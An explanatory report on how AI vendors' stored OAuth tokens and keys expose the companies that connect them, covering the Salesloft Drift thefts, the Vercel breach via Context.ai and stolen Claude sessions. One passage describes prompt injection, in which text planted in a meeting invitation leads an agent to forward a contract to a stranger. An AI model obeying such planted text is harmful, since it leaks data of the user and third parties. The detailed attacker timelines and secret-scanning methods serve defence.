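# Third-party AI vendors as a route into the organizations that use them

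## What does an AI vendor receive when a company connects it?

An AI vendor is an outside company whose AI product connects to a customer's systems. These products transcribe meetings, answer customers, search company files or write code, and most are of little use without access to data the customer keeps on a platform such as Google Workspace, Salesforce or GitHub. The deploying organization is the company whose data the product can reach, even if it never signed a contract, since a single employee can often make the connection alone. Connecting the product gives the vendor standing permission to read data on the platform, and often to change it. Since 2025, attackers have repeatedly broken into vendors and used these permissions to enter customers' systems.

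The vendor normally receives credentials that the platform issues under OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator authorize one service to act on another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice OAuth replaced, in which people typed their password for one service into another. The outside application had to store that password, typically in readable form, and could reach far more than it needed. Users could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too, and a break-in at any of them exposed the password. Under OAuth the vendor has its own credential, which gives less access and which the customer can cancel separately, but this working credential still sits on servers the customer does not run.

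### The exchange, step by step

A hypothetical employee, Marta, works in sales at a mid-sized company and wants an AI meeting assistant that reads her calendar, joins her calls and writes up notes. She clicks a button on the vendor's website to connect her work Google account.

The vendor has already registered its application with Google. Google gave it a public client identifier and a client secret, which serves as the application's password. The vendor also gave Google the web address to send people back to.

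When Marta clicks, the vendor's site redirects her browser to a Google page. The link contains the client identifier, the return address, a value that lets the vendor match the reply to her browser, and a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading calendar events or editing files, and each platform defines its own. The assistant requests only one scope, which lets it read the calendar.

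Google now signs Marta in. If her employer requires multi-factor authentication, she also supplies a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. Google then shows her a consent screen. According to Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications*, the screen shows the application's name and the Google services the application wants to access with her authorization, and she can agree or refuse. She can't judge from either item how well the vendor will guard what it receives.

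She agrees, and Google records the permission. This lasting record is the grant that administrators review. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that an application exchanges for a token.) Google then sends her browser back to the vendor's address with an authorization code attached. The vendor cannot use the code itself to open her calendar. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most, because it travels through the browser, where the history or another script on the page might expose it. The vendor's server sends the code and the client secret directly to Google, which checks that the code belongs to that application.

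Google sends the application two strings of characters, an access token and a refresh token. The application presents the access token as its credential with each request. This token covers particular scopes and usually lasts a short time, one hour in Hardt's sample response. The refresh token lasts longer, and the application uses it to get new access tokens. The application sends the refresh token only to the part of the platform that issues tokens, never to the part that holds the data.

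The vendor stores both tokens on its servers, where Marta cannot see them. Her laptop, her browser and her employer's network are no longer involved. At six the next morning, the vendor's server sends Google the access token with a request for the day's events. Google checks that the token is valid, has not expired and covers the calendar, then returns the events. When the access token expires after an hour, the server uses the refresh token to get a new one. Google calls this offline access, and a meeting assistant needs it to check for early calls before Marta is awake.

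Users can also grant a vendor more access later. Google advises developers to request each scope when the application needs it, so that users don't face a long list on the first day. A month later, the assistant offers to read Marta's mail and prepare a briefing before each call. She clicks through a second consent screen, and Google can combine the new scope with the old one in a single authorization. If four hundred of her colleagues connect the same assistant, the vendor holds at least four hundred refresh tokens for this one employer, alongside those of its other customers.

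### Why a stolen token works without a password

The access token in this exchange is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in a companion to the core OAuth 2.0 specification, define as a token that "any party in possession" can use in any way that any other holder can. The application puts the word "Bearer" and the token into a line of its request, and needs no further proof of identity. Hardt acknowledges that the core specification gives the platform no way to check that the application presenting a token is the one that received it.

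Stricter designs existed from the start. Hardt's examples include a token type that requires the application to sign parts of each request with a separate key, so a copied token would not be enough. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits the bearer design with making OAuth practical and widely deployed, and adds that any disclosure of a token leads directly to a breach.

An attacker who copies Marta's access token from the vendor's server can use it without her password or second factor. Google checked both when she connected the assistant and then issued the token. Google does not check them again when a request arrives with a valid token.

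A refresh token is somewhat harder to abuse. The platform must tie it to the application that received it, and an application with a client secret has to present that secret along with the token, so a thief with only the refresh token should not be able to use it. But the vendor's servers need both to operate, so an intruder who can read one may well find the other. With both, the intruder can keep obtaining new access tokens until somebody cancels the refresh token or the vendor replaces its secret.

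In *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), the FBI warned companies that criminals had telephoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them into approving a malicious application in Salesforce. The FBI wrote that such an approval gets past multi-factor authentication, password resets and login monitoring, and that the traffic can look like that of a trusted product because Salesforce issues the tokens. The warning concerned applications that people had been tricked into approving, but a token stolen from an honest vendor gets past the login in the same way, since the platform receives a valid token and no new sign-in.

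Changing the password is the natural response to a suspected break-in, but whether it cuts off a connected application depends on that application's scopes. Winser and Chun (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, announced that from October of that year, changing the password on a company Google account would cancel the tokens of applications with access to the user's Gmail. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, this applies to both access tokens and refresh tokens, but not to those of programs built on Apps Script, Google's own scripting tool, even when they read mail.

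Google leaves a refresh token valid after a password change if the grant covers only the calendar, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid when changing their password?*, a support page from Nylas, a company that links other firms' software to mailboxes and calendars. So in the first month Marta could change her password and the assistant would go on reading her calendar. In the second month, after she has added mail, the same change would cut it off. Another Nylas support page, *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, lists other events that end a Google refresh token, including cancellation by the user and six months without use. An assistant that checks the calendar every morning never reaches the six-month limit. Other platforms set their own rules.

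### Other credentials a vendor may hold

Marta's connection is a user grant. One person approved it, and it reaches what that person can reach.

An administrator can grant access for many people at once. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a current version in which an administrator authorizes a connector to an outside service once, employees inherit access through the groups the company already uses to manage their logins, and the connector is in place when they first sign in. The company can then make and review the decision in one place, but one approval can open the accounts of several thousand people who never saw a consent screen, so a mistake can do more harm.

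Some connections involve no user. They use a service account, which belongs to an application. Google explains that the developer receives a pair of cryptographic keys, the application signs a request with the private key, and Google returns an access token without asking any user for consent. In business settings, a service account can also obtain delegated access to some company resources. Hardt describes a similar pattern, in which the application's own credentials replace a user's approval, and advises against issuing a refresh token in that case. The application doesn't need one, because it can use its own credentials to request a new access token at any time. An attacker who wants a service account's access would therefore target its private key, and resetting an employee's password would not make a stolen key useless.

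An API key is an even cruder credential. It is a fixed string that the platform generates for an account and that software sends with every request. It involves no exchange of codes and often has no expiry date, and anyone who copies it can generally use it. AI agents commonly run on API keys. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from another publication that 45.6 percent of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9 percent treat agents as separate identities. These figures are secondhand, so their decimals deserve little weight. When several agents share a key, an investigator cannot tell from the key alone which of them made a request.

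### What an AI agent adds

Most of this would also apply to a calendar tool from 2012. In a fixed integration, programmers decide in advance which requests the software will make. A tool that copies meetings into a sales database only reads events and writes records, even if its scopes would allow it to delete the whole calendar.

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through connected tools. 

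In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, South (2025) writes that an AI agent, unlike ordinary software, makes decisions while the model is running. Its behavior therefore changes with context, and the same instruction may lead to different actions. Ordinary software responds to button clicks and completed forms, whereas an agent interprets emails, documents and recordings and has to work out from them what the user meant to authorize.

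This makes the grant matter more. The fixed calendar tool's code restricted it to much less than its scope allowed. An agent lacks most of that restriction, and what the platform will refuse depends largely on the scope, which is coarse. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can check whether the agent may make transfers, but an ordinary scope can't specify the amount or the recipient. In the researchers' simulation, calls that kept the permitted kind of action but changed its details all passed the scope checks. This shows how little the platform would catch if an agent went wrong. It doesn't measure how often agents go wrong, because the calls were artificial and the result follows almost directly from what a scope is.

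Suppose the vendor now turns Marta's assistant into an agent, and she tells it to sort out her schedule for Thursday. It reads invitations and mail, moves two meetings and writes to a customer. To do this, it needs permission to edit the calendar and send mail, and it normally keeps those permissions after the task is done. South warns that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. If so, a colleague may be unable to tell whether Marta or the assistant moved a meeting.

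Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). A server program makes each system's data and functions available to the model in a common format. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month. The version released that month follows established OAuth practice more closely, so grants and tokens like those Marta created still matter when an agent connects through MCP.

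According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body concerned with such protocols, traditional OAuth deployments are often designed for fairly short interactions, while an agent's task may run for a long time, cross several systems and need more privileges midway. Long tasks give vendors a reason to hold refresh tokens. Requests for more privileges lead to more consent screens, and South expects people who see a great many of them to start approving by reflex.

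### How harm can arrive

Someone may steal the credentials. In August 2025, according to the FBI, attackers used compromised OAuth tokens for Drift, an AI chatbot from Salesloft, to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. This can happen even when the deploying organization's own logins are secure, because the vendor holds the tokens. The scopes limit what the thief can reach, and the exposure window, the time during which a stolen credential still works, limits how long the thief can use it.

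Data may also leak from the vendor without anyone accessing the platform. Marta's assistant keeps recordings, transcripts and summaries, and the vendor may pass some of them to its own suppliers, such as the firm that hosts its servers or the company whose model writes the summaries. An intruder at the vendor or one of these suppliers can take the copies without a token, and Google's logs will show nothing unusual because no request reaches Google. Canceling the grant stops the flow of new data but does not delete existing copies.

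The product may also misuse valid access. The agent may misread Marta's request, or an outsider may plant text in a meeting invitation that the agent follows as if it were her instruction, which is called prompt injection. The old calendar tool would only have copied that invitation into the sales database. An agent with permission to read and send mail could forward a customer's contract to a stranger, and Google would accept the request because it comes from the right application, carries a valid token, and falls within the scopes Marta approved.

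## How did tokens stolen from one chatbot maker expose hundreds of companies?

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and turn them into sales leads. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024, according to The Record. Companies typically connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Salesloft then holds OAuth tokens that give access to that data. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy records from companies around the world without having to break into any of them.

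### From Salesloft's code to its customers' tokens

The intrusion began more than four months before the thefts. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and posted the results on its security page, now the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*. According to the first findings, dated September 6, from March through June the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept source code. During those months the attacker downloaded content from several code repositories, added a guest user, set up workflows (automated jobs that GitHub runs for a project), and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

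Source code can lead to a cloud environment because software needs credentials to run. Programmers sometimes write a database password or a cloud key directly into the code, or keep it in an environment variable, a setting that the program reads when it starts. A password deleted from the current version of the code usually remains in the repository's history. According to Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of September 30, an attacker used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's login, to search for secrets, and then took repositories and secrets from environment variables. Cloudflare's annual threat report (2026) adds that the attacker searched code and repository history with TruffleHog, a free program that scans text for credentials.

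Two steps in the attack are still unexplained. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, or moved from there into AWS and obtained the tokens. Mandiant's published summary names the kinds of secrets taken but does not identify the one that gave access to AWS. The repairs give some indication of where the weaknesses were. Salesloft replaced secrets found in its code and stopped using personal access tokens and outside collaborators for GitHub access.

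The attack reached so many companies because of how Salesloft stored the tokens. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. The thefts went on for at least ten days. An access token that expires after about an hour would not have been enough on its own, so the attacker could presumably renew the tokens or go back for new ones, though Salesloft has not said which.

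### The thefts of August 8 to 18

Google's threat analysts published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on August 26. They reported that the thefts began by August 8 and continued until at least August 18. The attacker used a Python program to automate the data theft for each target. Some of the malicious requests carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Salesforce usually calls one customer's installation an "org", so the attacker had apparently prepared a tool for stealing from many customers in turn.

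The program first counted a customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieved the records. The attacker searched the copied data for passwords, AWS access keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, so the Google analysts concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted valid tokens.

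Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that his team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, which is an estimate of exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts. On the same day, Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", while Cloudflare, itself a victim, later wrote of hundreds. In September, Dissent (2025) reported in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken 1.5 billion Salesforce records from 760 companies. That figure is close to Google's, but it is weak confirmation because Google's had already been public for three weeks.

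On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google said the attacks stopped. In a notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect the chatbot and told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were not affected. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice gave no indication that tokens had already been stolen. An administrator could therefore have reconnected the chatbot without ever checking the logs.

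The assurance was also wrong. On August 28 Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to mailboxes, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. The analysts now advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the product as compromised. Krebs on Security reported that the attacker also held tokens for other services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google's account documents the use of stolen tokens only against Salesforce and those few mailboxes.

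Closing off the other connections was harder. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by changing the client keys it managed for its applications, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to cancel each key themselves at that service. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion also ends on September 5, more than two weeks after the revocation, though Salesloft had written in August that it saw no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. The published summary does not describe what the attacker did between the revocation and September 5.

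### Inside Cloudflare's Salesforce account

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact it and Salesforce to handle customers' support requests. Its timeline of the theft, given to the second in Coordinated Universal Time, shows what an attacker does with a vendor's token (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 22:14 on August 12 the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential from the Salesloft integration, and one second later requested a list of every type of record in the account. At 19:33 the next evening the attacker came back, looked up which fields a support case contains and ran a broad query on the cases. The query returned a fairly large amount of data, so some customer information left Cloudflare's account four days before the main export.

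Just after midnight on August 14, the attacker counted accounts, contacts and users. At 04:34 the attacker looked up the teams that handle cases, and at 11:09 confirmed that this was a live system and not a test copy. The attacker also looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests, and Cloudflare believes the purpose was to stay below them and escape notice. After about two days of inactivity, the attacker logged in again on August 16 and only counted the support cases.

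The main theft happened the following morning. The attacker logged in at 11:11:23 from a new internet address, counted the cases again and at 11:11:56 started an export through Salesforce's Bulk API, a function for moving large volumes of data. The export finished at 11:15:18. At 11:15:42 the attacker deleted the export job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

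Any security team would have had little chance of stopping such a short export once it began. Cloudflare had a better chance during the preceding four and a half days, when the attacker was using a chatbot's credential from unfamiliar IP addresses to study how its support department worked. According to Clari/Salesloft, Drift's genuine traffic comes only from a published list of addresses, and customers should suspect any connection from elsewhere. Okta, which sells login software, blocked an attempt on its own Salesforce data by restricting which addresses could connect.

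The attacker exported Cloudflare's customer cases on August 17, and Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23. Salesloft had revoked the connections on August 20, but Cloudflare had no indication then that the public notice concerned its own account. By August 25 it had started a wider response, in which it disabled the Drift user account, revoked the application's client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems. It also disconnected every other outside product from Salesforce, gave each one new secrets before reconnecting it, and set up a process to replace those secrets weekly. Cloudflare told its affected customers on September 2.

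### Why support tickets put other companies at risk

The attacker took the subject lines and text of Cloudflare's support cases and the customers' contact details, but no attachments. The breach did not affect Cloudflare's own services or infrastructure. Business contact details are mostly useful for fraud and phishing. The case text was more dangerous because customers reporting a fault often paste in logs, settings or keys. Cloudflare does not ask for secrets, but some customers had included them.

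Cloudflare wrote tools to search the stolen text for strings with the format or randomness of a Cloudflare credential. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. It could not cancel credentials issued by other companies, such as an AWS key or the password to another supplier's service, that a customer might have pasted into a ticket, and it advised customers to treat anything they had ever shared in a ticket as compromised.

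The theft could therefore reach companies that had never used Drift. Suppose a retailer includes an API token in a support request to Cloudflare so that an engineer can reproduce a fault. The retailer has no contract with Salesloft and never approved a connection to it. The attacker still obtains the token, through Salesloft and then Cloudflare, and can change whatever it controls until someone replaces the token. Revoking Drift's access to Salesforce doesn't help the retailer, because the attacker already has its token, which is a separate credential.

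Finding such secrets takes little skill. The identifiers of long-term AWS keys begin with the letters AKIA, so a text search can find them among millions of records. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to search their own records for the same letters and for words such as "password" and "secret", and to run TruffleHog, a scanner the attacker also used. These were essentially the same searches the attacker had begun days or weeks earlier. The law firm McDermott noted in a client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, that several other victims had reported passwords, API keys and system configurations in their stolen support records. The firm recommended keeping secrets out of ordinary support channels or encrypting them separately.

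There is some evidence that the attacker tried secrets of this kind. At 11:51 on August 9, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker used TruffleHog to test a Cloudflare customer's API token, which didn't work. Cloudflare could not establish where the token came from but thought it may have come from another Drift customer's data. If so, the attacker was testing stolen secrets about a day after the first known thefts. In late August, McLellan told CyberScoop that Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations.

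In November, the group made a larger claim after a breach at Gainsight, another company whose software connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reported the group's statement that secrets from the Drift theft had helped it reach another 285 Salesforce accounts through Gainsight. Gainsight had earlier confirmed that it was among the Drift victims, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), and The Hacker News (2025) reported that the "Multi-Org-Fetcher" label appeared in both thefts. But whoever runs a program can choose its label, and Google and Salesloft had published this one in August, so anyone could have copied it. The claim is plausible, but it rests mainly on the group's own word.

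### The role of AI and the identity of the attacker

The attacker took tokens from storage and sent requests straight to Salesforce, so Drift's AI played no part in the attack. A simple contact form with the same permissions would have exposed the same records if its vendor had stored tokens in the same way. Sophos (2025), a security company, had the chatbot but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, and judged that this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

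The attacker may well have used AI. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that the attacker had used generative AI to work out which database tables held the most valuable information, moments before entering customers' systems. Salesforce is large and specialized, and a language model could have supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. Google did not mention any use of AI in its advisory. In September 2025 Cloudflare described an advanced actor and a sophisticated attack, but by 2026 it was citing the case as proof that unsophisticated individuals can carry out breaches on this scale.

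Google calls the attacker UNC6395, where UNC stands for "uncategorized", and Cloudflare calls it GRUB1. Both companies published the same two main internet addresses and several of the same software labels, so the names almost certainly refer to the same activity. At the end of August, members of a Telegram channel that borrowed the ShinyHunters name claimed responsibility for the attack but offered no proof. Larsen told Krebs on Security that he saw no compelling evidence that ShinyHunters or any other known group was responsible, and that the channel's members seemed to know only what was already public.

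In September, the FBI described UNC6395 as a criminal group and listed it separately from UNC6040, which phoned employees and whose victims received extortion demands in the name of ShinyHunters. Two months later, Security Boulevard attributed the Drift thefts to ShinyHunters without qualification. *Cyber Threat Landscape*, a set of Cloudflare slides by Voci, placed the attacker in Russia and gave the motive as unknown, "possibly financially motivated". The slides offer no evidence for the location, and being based in Russia would not by itself rule out a link to ShinyHunters, whose membership Krebs on Security describes as fluid.

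## What happens when an employee connects an AI tool on their own?

The companies in the Drift thefts had chosen to use the chatbot, so each could find out that Salesloft had access to its data. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, traced a break-in to an AI product it had never bought. At least one employee had apparently signed up for the product with a work Google account and given it broad access.

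"Shadow AI" is a common name for AI tools that employees adopt without their employer's approval. Neither company has said whether anyone at Vercel approved this one. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), most organizations let employees authorize whatever tools they need, with little central review. The employer may therefore never examine the vendor's security.

The product was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched in June 2025. Anyone could sign up and have AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the agents could also act in a user's other applications through another outside service, which the company does not name. The Vercel employee granted "Allow All" permissions.

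No single source covers the whole attack. Vercel (2026) describes what happened in its own systems, and Context.ai describes the intrusion into its servers. *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), by the security firm Hudson Rock, describes how the attack probably began.

### An infected computer and a break-in at Context.ai

Hudson Rock collects data that criminals have stolen with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, login sessions and keys from a computer. It reports that an infostealer called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The browser history showed that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, and criminals often hide Lumma in such files. The stolen credentials included logins for Google Workspace and the company's support account, as well as keys and logins for three services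 used by software developers.

Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the attacker got into Context.ai through an infostealer infection. It has only one such infection on record for the company, from about a month before the intrusion. The timing is suggestive, but the link is still an inference. Hudson Rock can see only the stolen data it has obtained, and its list of credentials includes none for AWS, where the intrusion took place. Hudson Rock also sells monitoring for such infections. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as one of its sources, but that statement does not mention an infected computer.

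Vercel and Context.ai both say the attacker reached Vercel through the Vercel employee's Google account, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Hudson Rock suggests that the infected Context.ai employee's access to Vercel's platform also helped. Context.ai was apparently a Vercel customer, and the employee belonged to its team there and had opened the pages where the team kept its settings and secrets. But those pages would have exposed Context.ai's own projects, not Vercel's internal systems.

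Context.ai writes that in March it found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment, which ended the consumer product. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel and investigating further, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. It says the theft happened before it shut the environment down.

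Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it. Context.ai has not said whether it revoked its users' tokens in March. If it had assumed that the intruder took everything on the servers, it could have revoked them all at once, as Salesloft and Salesforce did with Drift's connections to Salesforce. That might still have been too late for Vercel, because Trend Micro dates the first use of the employee's token to March, although neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's statement gives a date.

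Context.ai also connected to Google accounts through a Chrome extension. Jaime Blasco, the technology chief of Nudge Security, found that the extension had its own grant to read a user's Google Drive files and that Google had removed the extension from the Chrome store on March 27, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). The security company OX Security believes the attack on Vercel began when the employee installed this extension, while Context.ai refers to a sign-up for the office suite. The extension's grant has a different identifier from the one Vercel published, so administrators at other companies who searched only for the published identifier would have missed it.

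### From one Google account to customers' secrets

Vercel writes that the attacker used the compromise of Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then used that account to reach the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into one of Vercel's environments and then through other systems, listing and decrypting customers' environment variables.

Vercel has not disclosed how the attacker got from a token to control of the account. An OAuth token does not normally let its holder sign in as the user. Trend Micro lists several possibilities. The attacker may have found something in the employee's mail or documents that gave further access, or may have used the company's single sign-on (one login that opens many services) or another internal tool connected through OAuth.

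Environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, also played a part in the Drift case. Suppose a small online shop runs on Vercel. Its program needs the password to a customer database and a key for charging cards. To keep these out of the code, the developer enters them on a Vercel settings page, under names such as DATABASE_URL, and Vercel supplies them whenever the program runs. Vercel then holds the shop's secrets, along with those of its other customers.

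Vercel let developers mark a variable as "sensitive", which meant programs could use the value but no one could read it back. At the time of the attack, developers had to choose this setting for each variable, and values without it stayed visible on the settings page. Vercel has found no evidence that the attacker read any variables marked sensitive.

Published accounts disagree about whether Vercel encrypted the other variables. In one table, Trend Micro states that it did not, citing Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, but in the same article it also reports his statement that Vercel encrypts all customers' variables in storage. Vercel's own description of values that "decrypt to plaintext" fits that statement. Encryption in storage protects against disk theft but gives little protection against an intruder working through an account for which the system decrypts the values.

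Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 of them at Vercel. Many contain ordinary settings rather than credentials, but one project may contain keys to a database, a payment service and an email service, and a thief can use each of them without returning to Vercel. Vercel therefore warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not make them safe. They had to replace the credentials at the services that had issued them.

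One Vercel customer may have seen the effects of the breach nine days before the company disclosed it. Andrey Zagoruiko wrote on X that OpenAI had notified him on April 10 that one of his API keys had leaked, and that this key had never existed outside Vercel. OpenAI usually sends such notices when it finds a key in a public place, and nobody has explained how this one got there. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public report and does not show that Vercel knew of the breach on April 10.

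Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and has not said how many there were. On April 22 and 23 it reported that a wider search of its logs had found a small number of additional accounts compromised in the same incident. The search also found some customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not appear to have started at Vercel. The company attributed these to social engineering or malware, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* (2026). Rauch said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that intelligence pointed to malware being distributed to find valuable tokens, including keys to Vercel accounts. This would fit Hudson Rock's explanation of how the attack began but does not confirm it.

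The breach could have spread to companies that had no account with Vercel. Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, and distributes its software through npm, a public registry from which developers install packages. An attacker who altered one of those packages could have reached the companies that installed it. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering. According to The Hacker News, it also announced that new variables would be sensitive by default, so that a secret would not stay readable because a developer forgot to mark it as sensitive.

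Someone using the ShinyHunters name offered the stolen data for $2 million, and Hudson Rock accepted the attribution to the group. Austin Larsen, the Google analyst who had also doubted the group's claim to the Drift thefts, thought the seller was probably an impostor. Trend Micro reported that known members of the group denied involvement. Vercel called the attacker highly sophisticated, and Rauch suspected the attacker had help from AI because of the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel.

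### How the two companies explain the breach

On April 19, Vercel wrote that the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai", a tool that one Vercel employee used. Context.ai replied the same day that Vercel was not its customer and that an employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All". It added that Vercel's own settings appear to have let that choice grant such broad permissions.

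The two accounts are compatible, but each company stresses the failure that the other could have prevented. Context.ai lost the tokens, and it does not explain why an investigation by a leading forensic firm missed the theft for a month. Vercel's bulletin does not explain why one employee's account led to so many customers' secrets. It also does not discuss the company's Google Workspace settings, although Google lets administrators stop employees from approving unknown applications.

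Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai in the commercial sense, as Context.ai has pointed out, but this had little bearing on the risk, because Context.ai's server still held a token for a Vercel work account. It does help explain why Vercel received no warning. A vendor that discovers a breach usually starts with its customer list, and Vercel would not have been on it. However, the employee had signed up with a Vercel address, so Context.ai could presumably have found the connection by searching its user list.

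Context.ai gives no exact date for its discovery in March, so the public disclosure on April 19 came between 19 and 49 days later. During that time, other users' employers had no public notice that an intruder might have those users' tokens. Vercel estimated that the compromise of the application could affect hundreds of users across many organizations, and published the application's identifier so that administrators could look for it.

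The early reconstructions were also unreliable. Trend Micro at first dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and estimated that the attacker had stayed for 22 months. Two days after the disclosure, it corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months, and withdrew its suggestion that secrets across the whole platform were exposed. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 180 days after its first notice, when it reported that it had completed all the repairs. The bulletin does not describe what work remained over the summer.

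### Personal Claude accounts linked to work data

An employee can also connect work data to a personal account with a large AI company. A thief could then take over that account even if the vendor itself is secure. In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed some users of its assistant, Claude, to tell them that somebody was stealing their login sessions.

When a user logs in to a website, the site stores a session cookie in the browser so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the cookie can often use it on another computer to get into the account without the password or second factor, much as with a bearer token. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces a large part of Anthropic's email, which one recipient posted on Reddit. Anthropic wrote that common infostealers, including Lumma, had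 copied the sessions from users' computers and that it had no reason to connect the malware with Claude. The recipient who posted the email blamed a pirated game for the infection.

The thieves used the accounts to "consume their usage", in Anthropic's words. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions and removed saved payment cards. It also refunded charges it identified as unauthorized, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026). Malwarebytes thought the thieves probably wanted free use of a paid service. The published text of Anthropic's notice does not mention anyone using a stolen session to read connected mail or files.

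According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, anyone with a Claude account can connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and Claude can then search whatever that Google account can open. Claude normally asks for approval before it sends mail or shares a file. This protects the user from Claude's mistakes, but an attacker who takes over the user's session can give the approval. Anthropic also stores the data Claude retrieves as part of the chat that used it, so old chats may contain work documents even after the user disconnects Google.

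Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026) gives some idea of how many such sessions are in circulation. Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers that someone had released on Telegram, and found 561 Anthropic login tokens on 404 of the machines. When the data was released on August 2, 164 of those tokens had not expired. Google tokens were on 4,144 machines, about seven in ten, although that count mixes work and personal accounts.

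Suppose an employee connects a work mailbox to a personal Claude account at the office and later opens Claude on the family's PC. The connection belongs to the Claude account, so an infostealer on the PC could give a thief a way to the work mailbox, even if nobody had ever logged in to work from that machine. The connection gives little extra access to a thief who already has the employee's work session with Google.

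An employer cannot sign an employee out of a personal Claude account, but a Google Workspace administrator can disconnect Claude from the employee's work account. Google's *Manage a user's security settings* describes a page where an administrator can see every outside application with access to an employee's work account, what it can reach and when the employee authorized it, and can remove that access. The employee can restore the connection by signing in to the application again, so an administrator who wants to end it permanently has to block the application for the organization. When an administrator restricts a service such as Gmail, Google also revokes the tokens of applications that the administrator has not marked as trusted.

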